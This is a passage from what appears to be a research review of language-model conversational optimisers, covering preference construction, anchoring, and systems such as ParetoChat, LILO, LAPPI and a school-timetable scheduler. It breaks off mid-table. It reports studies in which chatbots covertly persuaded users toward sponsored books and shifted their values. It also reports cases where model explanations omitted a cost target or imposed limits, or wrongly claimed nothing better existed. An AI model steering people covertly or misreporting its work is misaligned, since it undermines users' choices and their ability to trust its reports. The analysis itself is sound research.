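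A 1990 analysis by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also gives this side some support. It found that only 10 per cent of reversals came from preferences that ran in a circle. Nearly two-thirds came from people overpricing the long shot, meaning that they named a price for the bet but preferred that amount of money when offered both. We would expect this if people had a settled preference and the pricing question distorted it. However, the researchers cautioned that no independent evidence shows that choices are the true measure and prices the faulty one. The market results can also be read in two ways, because penalties for inconsistency may reveal an existing preference or train people to adopt one.

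Fischhoff's 1991 paper "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?" treats the two views as ends of a range. At one end, people have a ready answer to any question about their values. At the other, they have only a few basic values and must derive the rest when someone asks. Where a person falls on this range can differ by topic. Slovic applies the constructive view to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. By that standard, a parent may well have a stable view on whether 7:50 is too early for their own child, but not on how many minutes of disruption at other schools would be worth accepting to have a hundred fewer students at the peak.

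The difference matters for tests with simulated stakeholders. Ceyhan and Drossman et al. both gave their simulated stakeholders a fixed utility function before the conversation started. Such a stakeholder can omit a preference or express it vaguely, but can't form one during the conversation. Ceyhan accepts that real preferences may be incomplete and may change as people learn what is attainable, and describes the utility functions as a way to compare methods.

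### Suggesting an option that one more preference would make best

Example critiquing is a technique for bringing out preferences that people have not mentioned or not yet formed. The system shows a few real options, the person says what is wrong with them, and the system adds each criticism to a model of what the person wants. Viappiani and colleagues give the example of a student choosing among seven places to live. She has asked only for a low rent, but she would also like unfurnished housing within ten minutes of the university, and option 4 would suit her best.

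| Option | Rent | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished | Score as a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes | Already shown |
| 2 | 500 | Room | 32 | Yes | 0.13 |
| 3 | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No | 0.45 |
| 4 | 600 | Studio | 5 | No | 0.49 |
| 5 | 650 | Apartment | 32 | No | 0 |
| 6 | 700 | Studio | 2 | Yes | 0.03 |
| 7 | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No | 0 |

The system has to store her criticisms. If it only looks for something similar to the last option that also addresses the latest complaint, it can return to options she has already rejected. She rejects option 1 because it is furnished and gets option 3, asks for something closer and gets option 7, then objects to the rent and gets option 3 again, without ever seeing option 4.

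Even a system with a good memory has to decide what to show before she has said much. Showing only the cheapest places gives her no reason to mention distance. The closest place, option 6, is expensive partly because it is furnished, so it makes a short walk look more expensive than it is. Option 5 differs most from option 1, but she could get each of those differences elsewhere for less rent. Viappiani and colleagues propose the look-ahead principle, which is to suggest options that are not the best given what the person has said so far, but that would probably become the best if the person stated one more preference.

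The scores in the table put a number on this. Options 1 and 2 are cheaper than option 4, so they dominate it while rent is the only stated preference. Option 4 escapes if the student turns out to care about something on which it beats both. The program assumes a chance of 0.5 that she has a preference about each of the other three features. If she does, the chance that the preference favours option 4 over the two cheaper places is 0.5 for type, 0.5 for furnishing and 0.2 for distance. The score is the chance that at least one feature rescues it:

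1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.5)(1 − 0.5 × 0.2)(1 − 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.49

In simulations with nine preferences, look-ahead suggestions of this kind uncovered about 70 per cent of the hidden ones, compared with 17 per cent for options with extreme values and 5 per cent for options chosen for variety. These figures are biased in the method's favour, because the simulated users followed a rule that made them state a preference exactly when the look-ahead principle predicts they would.

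The tests with people are more informative. In the winter of 2004–05, 63 students used an online tool to search for real housing. Those who saw only the best matches added an average of 0.64 preferences to their initial ones, and those who also saw suggestions added 1.46. Both groups went through about three rounds, so the suggestions brought out more preferences without lengthening the process.

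A supervised experiment tested whether 40 students could find their best apartment using two versions of the tool. One version showed six best matches, and the other showed three best matches and three suggestions. Each student used both versions, then looked through all 100 apartments to decide which was really the best. Of the half who started without suggestions, 45 per cent found their best apartment at first, rising to 80 per cent after they had also used the version with suggestions. Of the half who started with suggestions, 72 per cent found it at first, and 67 per cent had it after a further search without suggestions. Across both orders, students stated 5.8 preferences with suggestions and 4.8 without.

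The fairest comparison is between the two groups' first attempts, 45 and 72 per cent, because practice cannot explain the difference. But with only about twenty people in each group, a gap of that size is not conclusive. The researchers also could not confirm that suggestions helped by making people state more preferences. They think people may have stated better ones.

In this experiment, students chose apartments that cost about 7 per cent more on average when they had suggestions. Viappiani and colleagues take this as a sign of satisfaction, since people pay more for something that suits them better. But students would also have chosen more expensive apartments if the suggestions had persuaded them to want more than they came for.

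### The first proposal and the route

If people form preferences by reacting to proposals, the choice of proposals can affect what they come to prefer. Korhonen, Moskowitz and Wallenius (1990), in *Choice Behavior in Interactive Multiple-Criteria Decision Making*, had 72 management students use a program to choose among 33 washing machines and then among 43 real homes in Helsinki. The students set targets, looked at a graph of Pareto-optimal options, picked one and repeated this as often as they liked. Of their 72 final choices of washing machine, 42 were unsupported, meaning that no weighted sum could have returned them.

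The students stopped early, after an average of 1.9 rounds for the washing machines and 2.3 for the homes. Even so, 32 per cent contradicted themselves at least once over the washing machines and 18 per cent over the homes, preferring one option to another and later reversing that preference. Two of the researchers suspected carelessness, but they also contradicted themselves when they tried the program. Some of the students may have been indifferent between the options or still exploring. Korhonen and colleagues doubt that they were exploring, because they stopped so soon, but think indifference is possible.

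They explain both findings by sensitivity to losses. People compare each option with the one they currently have, and a loss on one objective counts for more than an equal gain on another. Every move between Pareto-optimal solutions involves a loss on some objective, so people soon run out of appealing moves. Suppose that, to the transport coordinator, 112 fewer students at the peak are worth exactly three minutes of average change, which makes schedules A and B equally good. If losses count one and a half times as much as gains, moving in either direction brings a gain worth 3 and a loss worth 4.5. The coordinator therefore stays with whichever schedule they started from, and would report having compared the two and preferred that one.

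The experiment only partly supports this explanation. The researchers could test it on 45 students in the housing task, and it fitted the answers of 39. But an ordinary weighted sum, with no extra weight on losses, fitted 19 of those 39 equally well. All the students began from the same option, so the results can't show how much the starting point mattered.

Korhonen and Wallenius returned to these questions in 1997. In Ceyhan's summary of their observations, people reconsider options they had discarded, make mistakes and gradually learn preferences they did not have at the start. They stop after a few rounds because they are satisfied, tired or more sensitive to losses than to gains, and the final solution may depend on the starting point and the path taken from it.

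Buchanan and Corner (1997), in *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods*, tested whether the starting solution influences where people end up. They had people solve a problem with three objectives using two methods. In the Zionts–Wallenius method, where the program uses each comparison to narrow down the weights, the starting solution did influence the final one. This is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial value. With a method that let people search freely, the effect was not statistically significant. A conversation resembles free search in that the user can ask for anything, but the system usually picks the first solution. If it begins by weighting the objectives equally, the unit for load determines whether the coordinator sees schedule A or schedule D first, so an arbitrary choice of unit could determine the anchor.

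A single number in a question can have a similar effect. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, asked 320 people about renting an apartment for between €700 and €1,500 a month. Participants had to find the rent at which a reduction from €1,500 to that figure was worth as much to them as a further reduction to €700, which is a standard way to draw a curved rating. The questions first suggested low rents to some people (€860, then €1,020) and high rents to others (€1,340, then €1,180), and then everyone named their own figure. The average answer was 42 per cent of the way up the range in the low group and 49 per cent in the high group, a difference of about €56. For commuting distance, the averages were 40 and 45 per cent.

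Shifts of this size can change a recommendation. Before the rating questions, each participant had adjusted three apartments until they were equally attractive, so the additive formula should have given the third one a score of 0.5. The score calculated from the rating curves was above 0.5 for 82 per cent of the high group but only 51 per cent of the low group. For rent, the distortion shrank when the questions contained no starting figure or both a low and a high one.

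### What a language model adds

Older interactive methods could influence people only through the options and numbers they presented. A language model also describes each option and selects which considerations to mention. Both can shift people's priorities, even when the model is instructed not to recommend anything.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to support their reasoning without recommending a decision or promoting any values. The others first read a fixed text of considerations that the same models had generated. All then completed a standard questionnaire about their values. Those who had talked to a model gave more priority to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to social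 ones than the readers did. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model. How favourably participants rated the model did not predict how far their priorities moved.

The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. Even a temporary effect matters, though, if the person approves a timetable before it fades. The questionnaire measured broad values, and nobody in this experiment traded measurable objectives against each other, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an optimiser.

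Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied deliberate steering with real goods. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a large catalogue, a random fifth of which they had secretly marked as sponsored. Sponsored books made up 22 per cent of choices when people used an ordinary search page that ranked those books near the top. The share was 27 per cent with a chatbot that put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, which was not a significant increase. It was 61 per cent when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. The order of the options therefore mattered much less than what the chatbot wrote about them.

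Only 22 per cent of those who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any bias. With an explicit warning and a "Sponsored" label, 56 per cent still chose a sponsored book, which was not a statistically significant drop. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent, 41 per cent chose one.

Whoever runs a conversational optimiser often has a stake in the result. For example, a school district that pays for its buses benefits when fewer are needed at peak times. The district would not normally tell its system to promote a particular timetable, but an instruction to keep costs down could affect how the model describes every schedule.

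### Telling discovery from steering

Suppose the coordinator sees schedule A first, talks with the system for ten minutes and then chooses B. The transcript could look the same whether the system helped the coordinator find out what they wanted or talked them into it. If the coordinator had no view beforehand, there is no original preference to compare with the result. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argued in 1993 that people who elicit values in such cases should work "not as archaeologists" but as architects who build something defensible. On this view, some influence is unavoidable, but the process can still be at fault if the result depends on things the coordinator would consider irrelevant, such as which schedule came up first.

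Checking whether a person's answers agree with one another is not enough. Sun and colleagues point out that someone can be consistent within one session but would have given different, equally consistent answers if the session had started elsewhere.

Varying the starting point is a better test. Researchers could randomly assign stakeholders to start at schedule A or schedule D, half to each, and compare their final choices. If the two groups end up with the same mix of schedules, the starting point did not matter. Using separate groups also prevents memories of one conversation from affecting the next. A single stakeholder can partly guard against the starting point's influence by seeing proposals from both ends before settling, and Korhonen and colleagues recommend using several starting points for this reason.

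However, varying the starting point would not expose a bias present in every conversation. All three models in the study by Rahman and colleagues moved people in the same direction, so conversations with any of them might reach the same result because of a shared bias rather than people's own preferences. To detect this, researchers would have to vary what the model favours. The book experiment did so by choosing the sponsored titles at random. The sponsored books were no better than the rest, so when far more than a fifth of people chose one, the promotion had to be the cause. A district could have the model praise a randomly chosen schedule in each conversation, then check whether people tended to choose the one it praised.

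Asking people again later can show whether they still agree with their choice once the conversation is over. The result depends on the delay and the task. The shift in values that Rahman and colleagues measured had gone by the next dilemma, but they also cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks. A choice that doesn't last is therefore a warning sign, but the re-check can't rule out steering, since a choice may last only because the steering was effective.

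Asking people whether they stand by their choice is a weak test of whether a chatbot shaped it, as the book experiment shows. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, and most of those who had wanted to keep theirs still did.

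A re-check is more demanding if the person has to choose again from all the serious alternatives, as the students in the housing experiment did from the full list of 100 apartments. In the school problem, the district could send schedules A to D to the coordinator a week later, in random order and without the model's commentary, and ask for a fresh choice.

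## How does a conversational optimiser turn words into a mathematical problem?

A conversational optimiser uses a language model to turn a stakeholder's phrase, such as "not too much upheaval", into a weight, a limit or a target for a solver. The model then runs the solver, explains the solution and repeats the process with the stakeholder's reaction. Because a solver does the searching, the solution satisfies the constraints of the problem the solver was given. The main risk is that this problem differs from the one the stakeholder had in mind.

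Designs differ in how much of the problem the language model may change. Some let it adjust a few settings, and others let it choose the scalarisation, estimate the stakeholder's utility function or build the whole problem.

### Four functions for a school timetable

In the most restricted of the school schedulers that Drossman and colleagues built, the language model can change the problem only by calling four functions.

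| Function | Effect on the problem | A request that might call for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix or forbid a start time | Sets x(q,t) to 1 or 0 for one school and time | "Everett shouldn't start at 7:50" |
| Change a weight | Alters α or β, the weights on peak load and average change | "The buses matter more than the disruption" |
| Cap an objective | Adds a limit on peak load or average change | "Keep the peak under 2,500" |
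| Remove a constraint | Deletes an earlier limit or fixed time | "Forget what I said about Everett" |

Before the conversation, the model reads instructions that set out the loop, the school data and a starting timetable, schedule A. The instructions require it to ask when a request is unclear, and to report the new timetable, its two totals and every limit it imposes.

Every school gets exactly one start time however the model uses these functions, whereas a model that writes its own code can break that rule without the stakeholder noticing. The functions also restrict what a stakeholder can express. None of them sets the thirty school-by-time preferences γ(q,t), because Drossman and colleagues judged that so many numbers would be too hard to tune. A parent who would only prefer an early start therefore gets a fixed one, and the solver keeps it, however badly this affects other schools,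 until the model removes it.

In one of their published conversations, for example, a language model with a hidden utility function played a parent at Ortega, a pre-kindergarten. The function gave 0.25 for a 7:50 start at Ortega and half that for an 8:40 start, 0.42 for an average change of at most 11.5 minutes, and 0.33 for a peak under 2,500 students.

| The parent's request | What the system did | Peak and average change |
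|---|---|---|
| An earlier start for Ortega | Asked which time would do, then fixed 7:50 | 2,453 students, 19.5 minutes |
| Less change for other schools | Tried a limit of about 12 minutes | No feasible timetable |
| The 8:40 start instead | Fixed 8:40 | 2,565 students, 11.5 minutes |
| A lower peak | Tried to get below 2,565 without more change | No feasible timetable |
| A lower peak with a little more change | Allowed 16 minutes, then 20 | 2,560 students, 14.5 minutes, both times |
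| Both numbers lower, even if Ortega is not at 7:50 | Let Ortega return to 9:30 | 2,453 students, 11.5 minutes |

The last timetable is schedule B, which meets both district-wide thresholds and has the highest utility this parent could get. No weighted sum alone can return B, but one with a cap on the peak can. Requiring a peak below 2,565 rules out schedule A. With equal weights and load in hundreds, B then has the lowest, and therefore best, score at 36.0, compared with 36.4 for D and 37.7 for C.

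Drossman and colleagues present this as a typical good conversation, but the fifth reply contains a serious error. The system told the parent that allowing up to 20 minutes of change would not lower the peak further, but schedule D with Ortega moved to 8:40 has a lower peak of 2,386 students and an average change of 19.5 minutes.

The most likely explanation is an instruction that any new cap must rule out the current solution. A cap just under 2,565 does that, and the solver can meet it by moving the Transition Training Center's five students to 8:40, which takes them off the peak and adds three minutes to the average change. With equal weights, that timetable scores 40.1 and the one with a peak of 2,386 scores 43.4, so the solver would return the first whether the limit on change was 16 minutes or 20. The language model treated the unchanged answer as proof that nothing better existed.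 It should have put nearly all the weight on peak load to find out how low the peak could go. Every function had worked correctly, and the parent had no way to spot the mistake.

### Choosing the scalarisation

ParetoChat, the system Ceyhan built for Just Eat Takeaway, lets the language model choose the form of the problem as well as its numbers. The model can use a weighted sum, a limit, a target point or an order of priority, and can add upper and lower bounds on the objectives, as long as the solver supports them. It cannot change the rules of the underlying problem, so it could not fix Ortega's start time. The advantage of this restriction is that the same system can work with any solver that accepts these scalarisations, given a short description of each objective.

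The system uses a separate prompt for each step. One separates each message into feedback, commands and questions, because a message such as "too expensive, try something faster" contains both feedback and a command. Another looks up the objectives and earlier solutions and returns a scalarisation. After the solver has run, the system uses a third prompt to explain the solution and the parameters that produced it, and to ask the user whether to save it. If the solver returns a solution the user has already seen, the system changes the parameters and tries again, up to three times.

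The school scheduler is instructed to handle ambiguity by asking a question, while ParetoChat's model is instructed to make "a reasonable assumption" based on common practice or on the scalarisations it used earlier.

Ceyhan demonstrates the system with 14 delivery plans that trade total cost against average delivery time. The solver rescales each objective so that its lowest value among the 14 is 0 and its highest is 1. These are the four plans that matter most here:

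| Cost (euros) | Delivery time (minutes) | Scaled cost | Scaled time | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 36 | 0.042 | 0.300 | 0.171 |
| 14,000 | 35 | 0.094 | 0.250 | 0.172 |
| 25,000 | 34 | 0.208 | 0.200 | 0.204 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 0.990 | 0.000 | 0.495 |

The user first asked for a solution that balanced both objectives equally. ParetoChat gave each a weight of 50 per cent and returned the plan costing 9,000 euros. The plan costing 14,000 euros scored about 0.001 worse, and ParetoChat would have returned it if cost had a weight of 48 per cent.

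Even that tiny margin exists only because two plans that nobody should choose set the upper ends of the cost and time scales. The first costs 101,000 euros for a 30-minute delivery time, which another plan achieves for 100,000. The second takes 50 minutes and costs 5,000 euros, although a different plan takes 49 minutes for the same cost. If the scales covered only Pareto-optimal plans, the plans costing 9,000 and 14,000 euros would tie exactly. The word "balanced" cannot settle whether saving one minute is worth 5,000 euros, and ParetoChat's reply did not indicate that this was the choice.

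The user saved the plan and asked for a delivery time "somewhere around 30 minutes". ParetoChat made 30 minutes part of a target point and returned a plan that takes 34 minutes and costs 25,000 euros. A target point needs a value for every objective, so the model must have supplied a cost target, which the user had not mentioned. With equal weights, any cost target from 5,000 to about 80,000 euros gives this plan. It misses the time target by 0.20 on the scaled axis and the cost target by at most 0.21, whereas the 35-minute plan misses the time target by 0.25. The 30-minute plan meets the time target but misses any cost target in that range by at least 0.20 (for example, by 0.95 if the target is 9,000 euros).

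The user then said that the cost had risen too much and asked for something in between. ParetoChat kept the equal weights but restricted cost to between about 9,000 and 25,000 euros and time to between 34 and 36 minutes. It returned the plan that had lost by 0.001 two rounds earlier, with a time of 35 minutes and a cost of 14,000 euros. The user seemed happy with it and saved it.

Bounds on both sides can also produce bad solutions, because a lower bound on cost can exclude a cheaper plan that is just as fast. Suppose the user had next asked for a plan between 14,000 and 25,000 euros. The only plan strictly between those costs is 35 minutes for 15,000 euros, which wastes 1,000 euros because the excluded 14,000-euro plan takes the same time. Ceyhan accepts this risk so that people can explore the region between two solutions. ParetoChat does not check new solutions for dominance, but the user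 can ask whether another solution dominates the current one.

### Tests against NIMBUS and the reference point method

Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with two of the older interactive methods on knapsack problems, which involve choosing items that fit a limited capacity, and set-partitioning problems, which involve choosing groups that together cover every element exactly once. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro both ran ParetoChat and played the stakeholder. The simulated stakeholder could not see its own utility function. It could learn its preferences only by submitting solutions and getting scores back, with at most 15 requests.

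The table shows how many of 30 runs ended at the highest-utility solution, with the average number of solutions inspected in brackets. Each set of 30 covers five problems and three sets of weights, with two runs of each combination.

| Problem and number of objectives | Utility function | ParetoChat | NIMBUS | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, 2 | Weighted sum | 15 (5.3) | 22 (14.0) | 7 (13.3) |
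| Knapsack, 3 | Weighted sum | 1 (6.1) | 0 (17.8) | 7 (18.1) |
| Knapsack, 4 | Weighted sum | 5 (5.6) | 3 (14.8) | 14 (19.5) |
| Set partitioning, 2 | Weighted sum | 20 (5.6) | 17 (10.5) | 19 (9.5) |
| Knapsack, 2 | Squared distance | 9 (6.6) | 15 (18.8) | 16 (15.0) |
| Knapsack, 3 | Squared distance | 1 (6.6) | 0 (20.9) | 4 (25.0) |
| Knapsack, 4 | Squared distance | 1 (5.4) | 2 (15.7) | 9 (21.5) |
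| Set partitioning, 2 | Squared distance | 18 (5.7) | 21 (10.6) | 27 (8.7) |

Over 240 runs per method, the success rate was 29 per cent for ParetoChat, 33 per cent for NIMBUS and 43 per cent for the reference point method. The three were close when utility was a weighted sum, with 41, 42 and 47 successes in 120 runs. With the squared-distance function, they had 29, 38 and 56 successes. Unsupported solutions may explain part of the difference. A weighted-sum utility function always has a supported solution among its best, but the best solution under a squared-distance function can be unsupported, and ParetoChat would miss it whenever its language model chose a plain weighted sum. Confirming this would require counting how often the model chose each scalarisation.

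The stakeholder inspected far fewer solutions with ParetoChat but made between six and nine requests on average with every method. ParetoChat returns one solution per request, while NIMBUS could return up to four and the reference point method up to one more than the number of objectives. The lower count is therefore little evidence of how well the requests worked. Fewer solutions would still help a person who finds comparing them tiring, but that person would also wait longer. ParetoChat's side of a session took about four to five minutes in total, compared with less than a minute and a half for the other methods.

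Most of the misses were small. On average, ParetoChat's final solution fell short of the best by at most 6.5 per cent of the distance between the best and worst Pareto-optimal solutions. On a Pareto front with many solutions, however, even a small shortfall can mean that many solutions are better than the one chosen. In the three-objective problems with squared distance, the average shortfall was 3.3 per cent, yet about a sixth of the Pareto-optimal solutions were better. The results also varied a lot between runs. On set partitioning with a weighted-sum utility function, ParetoChat found the best solution most often but had the worst average rank, because some runs ended with poor solutions.

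Longer conversations closed much of the gap. Ceyhan repeated the three- and four-objective tests with the weighted-sum utility function and an instruction to continue for at least 15 rounds. Successes rose from 1 to 9 with three objectives and from 5 to 7 with four, and the stakeholder inspected about 11 solutions instead of 6. With three objectives, this beat the reference point method, which had 7 successes and required the stakeholder to inspect more solutions. However, a simulated stakeholder doesn't get tired, and Ceyhan doubts that people would continue for so long.

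### "Minimise" does not always mean the minimum

Ceyhan also ran ParetoChat on two historical snapshots of the company's courier assignments. The solver assigns orders to couriers so as to reduce three totals: the delay in picking up orders, the delay in delivering them, and the couriers' travel time to the pickups (pickup duration). It accepts only weighted sums and orders of priority, so the language model could not use targets or bounds. The larger snapshot had 449 orders and 284 couriers, and produced this session:

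| Request | Scalarisation | Pickup delay (minutes) | Delivery delay (minutes) | Pickup duration (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimise pickup duration | Priority order | 105 | 1,629 | 336 |
| 2. Minimise delivery delay | 80% of the weight on delivery delay | 4 | 288 | 633 |
| 3. Minimise it further; what is the minimum? | The same weights | 4 | 288 | 633 |
| 4. The same request again | 90% of the weight on delivery delay | 4 | 285 | 668 |
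| 5. Use the lexicographic method | Priority order | 10 | 285 | 668 |
| 6. Minimise pickup delay | Priority order | 0 | 2,034 | 853 |
| 7. Find a balance | Equal weights | 4 | 368 | 476 |
| 8. Between 1 and 7 | Double weight on pickup duration | 5 | 439 | 429 |
| 9. Between 2 and 8 | 52.5% on delivery delay, 30% on pickup duration | 8 | 321 | 529 |

By the third request, the user was asking for the lowest achievable delivery delay. Minimising a weighted sum cannot establish that minimum, because the solution may include extra delay in exchange for shorter pickups.

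The eventual switch to a priority order did not improve the result. The delivery delay stayed at 285 minutes and the pickup delay rose from 4 to 10 minutes, so the previous solution dominated the new one. The misreading therefore led to several extra rounds but not to a worse assignment. An exact solver would not have returned the dominated solution, but the company's solver does not guarantee optimal solutions, so even with the correct reading, 285 minutes may not have been the minimum.

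The model was also inconsistent. In the smaller snapshot, it turned "Now minimize delivery delay" into a priority order straight away, then turned "Now minimize pickup duration" into a weighted sum. In the larger one, it did the reverse when given nearly the same words.

Always treating "minimise" as a priority order would also cause problems. In the sixth request, removing the last four minutes of pickup delay raised the delivery delay to 2,034 minutes, compared with 368 in a balanced solution. Few managers who ask to minimise pickup delay would want that. A weighted sum is often the more sensible reading of "minimise", while a priority order suits a question about what is possible. The model needs to determine which the user means, or show both results.

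Without bounds, the model also meets requests for something "in between" less reliably, because it can only mix the earlier weights. Its solution to the final request fell between the two earlier ones on delivery delay and pickup duration but had more pickup delay than either.

### Learning a utility function from comments

The school scheduler and ParetoChat use what a stakeholder has said to choose the next problem for the solver, but neither estimates the stakeholder's utility function. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does. It is for problems where testing a solution takes a lot of time or computation, such as car design, which needs a crash simulation for each candidate. The standard technique for such problems is Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide what to test next.

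In their notation, x is a set of design choices, y = f(x) is the measured outcome and g(y) is its utility to the stakeholder. The aim is to find the x with the highest g(f(x)), although the program knows neither function in advance. LILO works as follows:

1. The language model asks the stakeholder general questions about their goals and stores the answers.
2. The program tests a first batch of designs, chosen at random or suggested by the language model from background knowledge.
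3. The language model reads all the outcomes and earlier answers and asks new questions, which the stakeholder answers freely.
4. The language model takes pairs of tested outcomes and, using everything the stakeholder has said, labels which of the two that person would prefer.
5. The program fits a Gaussian process to these labels. This is a statistical model that gives every possible design an estimated utility and a measure of how uncertain the estimate is.
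6. A formula picks the next batch, favouring designs that have a high estimated utility or are uncertain enough that they might turn out well. The process then returns to step 3.

The labels in step 4 may be wrong, so the program does not treat them as facts. It assumes that the probability of a label favouring y over y′ is

Φ((g(y) − g(y′)) / (√2·λ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and λ is the amount of noise, which the program estimates. If the two utilities are equal, the probability is 0.5. If they differ by √2·λ, it is 0.84. One mistaken label therefore shifts the estimate only a little when many others contradict it.

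The school problem shows why comments can be more informative than comparisons. Its four Pareto-optimal schedules form six pairs. If a coordinator says that the peak must be under 2,500, the model can label B, C and D as better than A. If the coordinator adds that less change is better once that limit is met, the model can also rank B above C and C above D, so the two comments settle all six pairs.

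Kobalczyk and colleagues tested LILO on ten combinations of problems and utility functions, including vehicle safety and indoor climate. With one message per round, it matched or beat methods that received 8 to 16 comparisons or exact utility scores per round. Its advantage was largest at the start and shrank as the other methods collected more data. A language model that proposed designs by itself sometimes began well but then improved little. LILO also worked better when its language model compared pairs of outcomes than when it scored each outcome separately.

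These results depend on a very articulate stakeholder. The stakeholder was a second copy of the same language model, given a written description of the utility function, so it could explain which outcomes mattered and the shape of its preferences. A parent who has never weighed bus loads against disruption could not give such answers, and one message from that parent might be worth far fewer than eight comparisons.

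### Building the problem itself

All the systems so far start with a problem that a specialist has already defined. *LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) uses the conversation to fill in the problem's contents. In its trip planner, the user describes what they enjoy and the language model suggests places to visit. Once the user has picked some, the model scores each one from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the user's interests and estimates how long a visit would take. The program gets walking times from Google Maps and a time limit from the user. A solver then finds the route with the highest total score within that limit, with a slight preference for shorter trips.

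Twelve people planned day trips in cities they had never visited, with LAPPI and with ordinary tools (Google Maps, web search and ChatGPT). Four of the twelve plans made with ordinary tools exceeded the ten-hour limit, whereas all of LAPPI's routes kept to the limits their users had set. People found LAPPI more efficient and easier to use, and had more confidence in its plans, but they did not rate those plans as matching their preferences significantly better.

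The form of the problem is fixed, and users cannot see its limits. Even a seemingly small request, such as an early lunch, can fall outside them, because this solver cannot represent times of day. Kuroki and colleagues suggest letting the model write new constraints, which would remove this barrier but bring back the risk of errors in the code. One participant also wanted to know why the route left out certain places, which the system did not explain.

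### Can people catch a misreading?

Ceyhan thinks displaying the scalarisation and a record of earlier solutions is a necessary safeguard against misreadings. Research on related tools partly supports this. In *Dango* (2025), people used a language model to write programs that clean up data. When the first program was wrong, they took an average of 4 minutes 6 seconds to fix it with the basic version of the tool, and 2 minutes 41 seconds with a version that explained the program in plain steps and let them edit those steps. However, one participant complained that summaries of correct and partly incorrect programs looked so similar that comparing them took a long time.

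Noticing an error is also easier than repairing it. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) reports that explanations and examples helped people more in finding mistakes in database queries than in fixing them. Using a chatbot was the least popular way to fix queries, partly because it often introduced new errors. Language models have improved greatly since then, but the courier session has the same weakness. The user could see the weights but could correct the misreading only by naming the right method, which few stakeholders could do.

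Users could also make corrections with ordinary controls beside the chat. Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, had 18 people, mostly data journalists, make interactive maps with a tool that accepts both typed requests and direct edits through menus and sliders. The language model's changes appear in the same controls, where users can inspect them and undo them one at a time. This helped participants interpret the changes. Participants made only about 6 per cent of their edits by typing a request, mainly for repetitive changes or when they didn't know which control to use. A school scheduler could likewise show each limit as a slider. But a parent may not understand how a weight of 0.8 affects a timetable as well as a journalist understands how a colour setting affects a map.

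A display protects people only if it is complete. ParetoChat told its user that it had looked for a delivery time as close as possible to 30 minutes. A plan with exactly 30 minutes existed, but the system had not chosen it because of a cost target that the explanation left out. The school scheduler is instructed to state every limit it imposes, yet its last reply to the Ortega parent gave the new timetable without mentioning any limits. In both systems a language model writes the explanation, so it can omit or misdescribe a parameter. A program that prints the solver's actual settings would avoid this problem.

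People who cannot judge an optimiser's settings can more easily check the consequences. Most stakeholders would learn little from "I put 80 per cent of the weight on delivery delay", but they could use "a lower delay may be possible if couriers travel further" to decide what to ask next. In the first round of the delivery example, ParetoChat could have shown the two nearly tied plans side by side, so that the user saw at once that cutting the average delivery time by one minute costs 5,000 euros.

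## How much does a conversation achieve that a single request does not?

A stakeholder who dislikes a solution can object and get another, so a conversation should achieve more than a single request. Drossman and colleagues measured the difference by giving the same simulated stakeholders either one exchange or a whole conversation with the four-function school scheduler, then comparing the resulting schedules. They ran most of the experiments in the summer of 2025, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 playing both the scheduler and the stakeholders.

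### 436 simulated stakeholders

Each simulated stakeholder cares about the start time of one school and about the two district-wide objectives. Its utility for a schedule s is

U(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + w₃f₃(s)

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The parts are:

- f₁, for the stakeholder's own school, which is 1 at the preferred extreme (7:50 for some stakeholders, 9:30 for others), 0.5 at 8:40 and 0 at the other extreme
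- f₂, which is 1 if the peak load is no higher than the stakeholder's threshold L, and 0 otherwise
- f₃, which is 1 if the average change is no higher than the stakeholder's threshold R, and 0 otherwise

A schedule s scores U(s)/U* for a stakeholder, where U* is the highest utility that any of the 59,049 schedules gives that stakeholder. U* can be below 1 because a stakeholder's wishes may conflict. The success rate is the share of stakeholders who reach a score of 1.

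Drossman and colleagues chose thresholds to represent people who think in terms of acceptable levels. The thresholds are all or nothing, so a stakeholder with a limit of 2,500 students values a peak of 2,501 no more than one of 3,791. This probably makes single requests look worse than they would with a smoother utility function, because a system given only the request for "a lower peak" has to guess where the limit is.

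To get stakeholders who disagree about which schedule is best, the researchers took the roughly 20 schedules worth considering for each school and searched for weights and thresholds that would make each one the best choice. This produced 109 utility functions. The researchers combined each function with two communication styles, vague and precise, and two kinds of feedback, to make 436 stakeholders. Each stakeholder also got a random role, such as principal or transport coordinator.

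The feedback comes from a tool that the stakeholder can apply to any complete schedule. The binary version reports only whether the schedule has the highest attainable utility. The rich version also gives the schedule's utility, the maximum attainable, and the wishes it satisfies.

Every conversation starts from schedule A and ends when the stakeholder finds a best schedule, decides to stop, or has sent 20 messages. Its score is that of the best schedule found at any point. The researchers tested eight systems (two designs with three language models each, and two designs with one each) in 3,488 conversations, for about $800 in usage fees.

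### One message, a fuller message and a conversation

| What the stakeholder could do | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (schedule A) | 0.56 | 8.3% |
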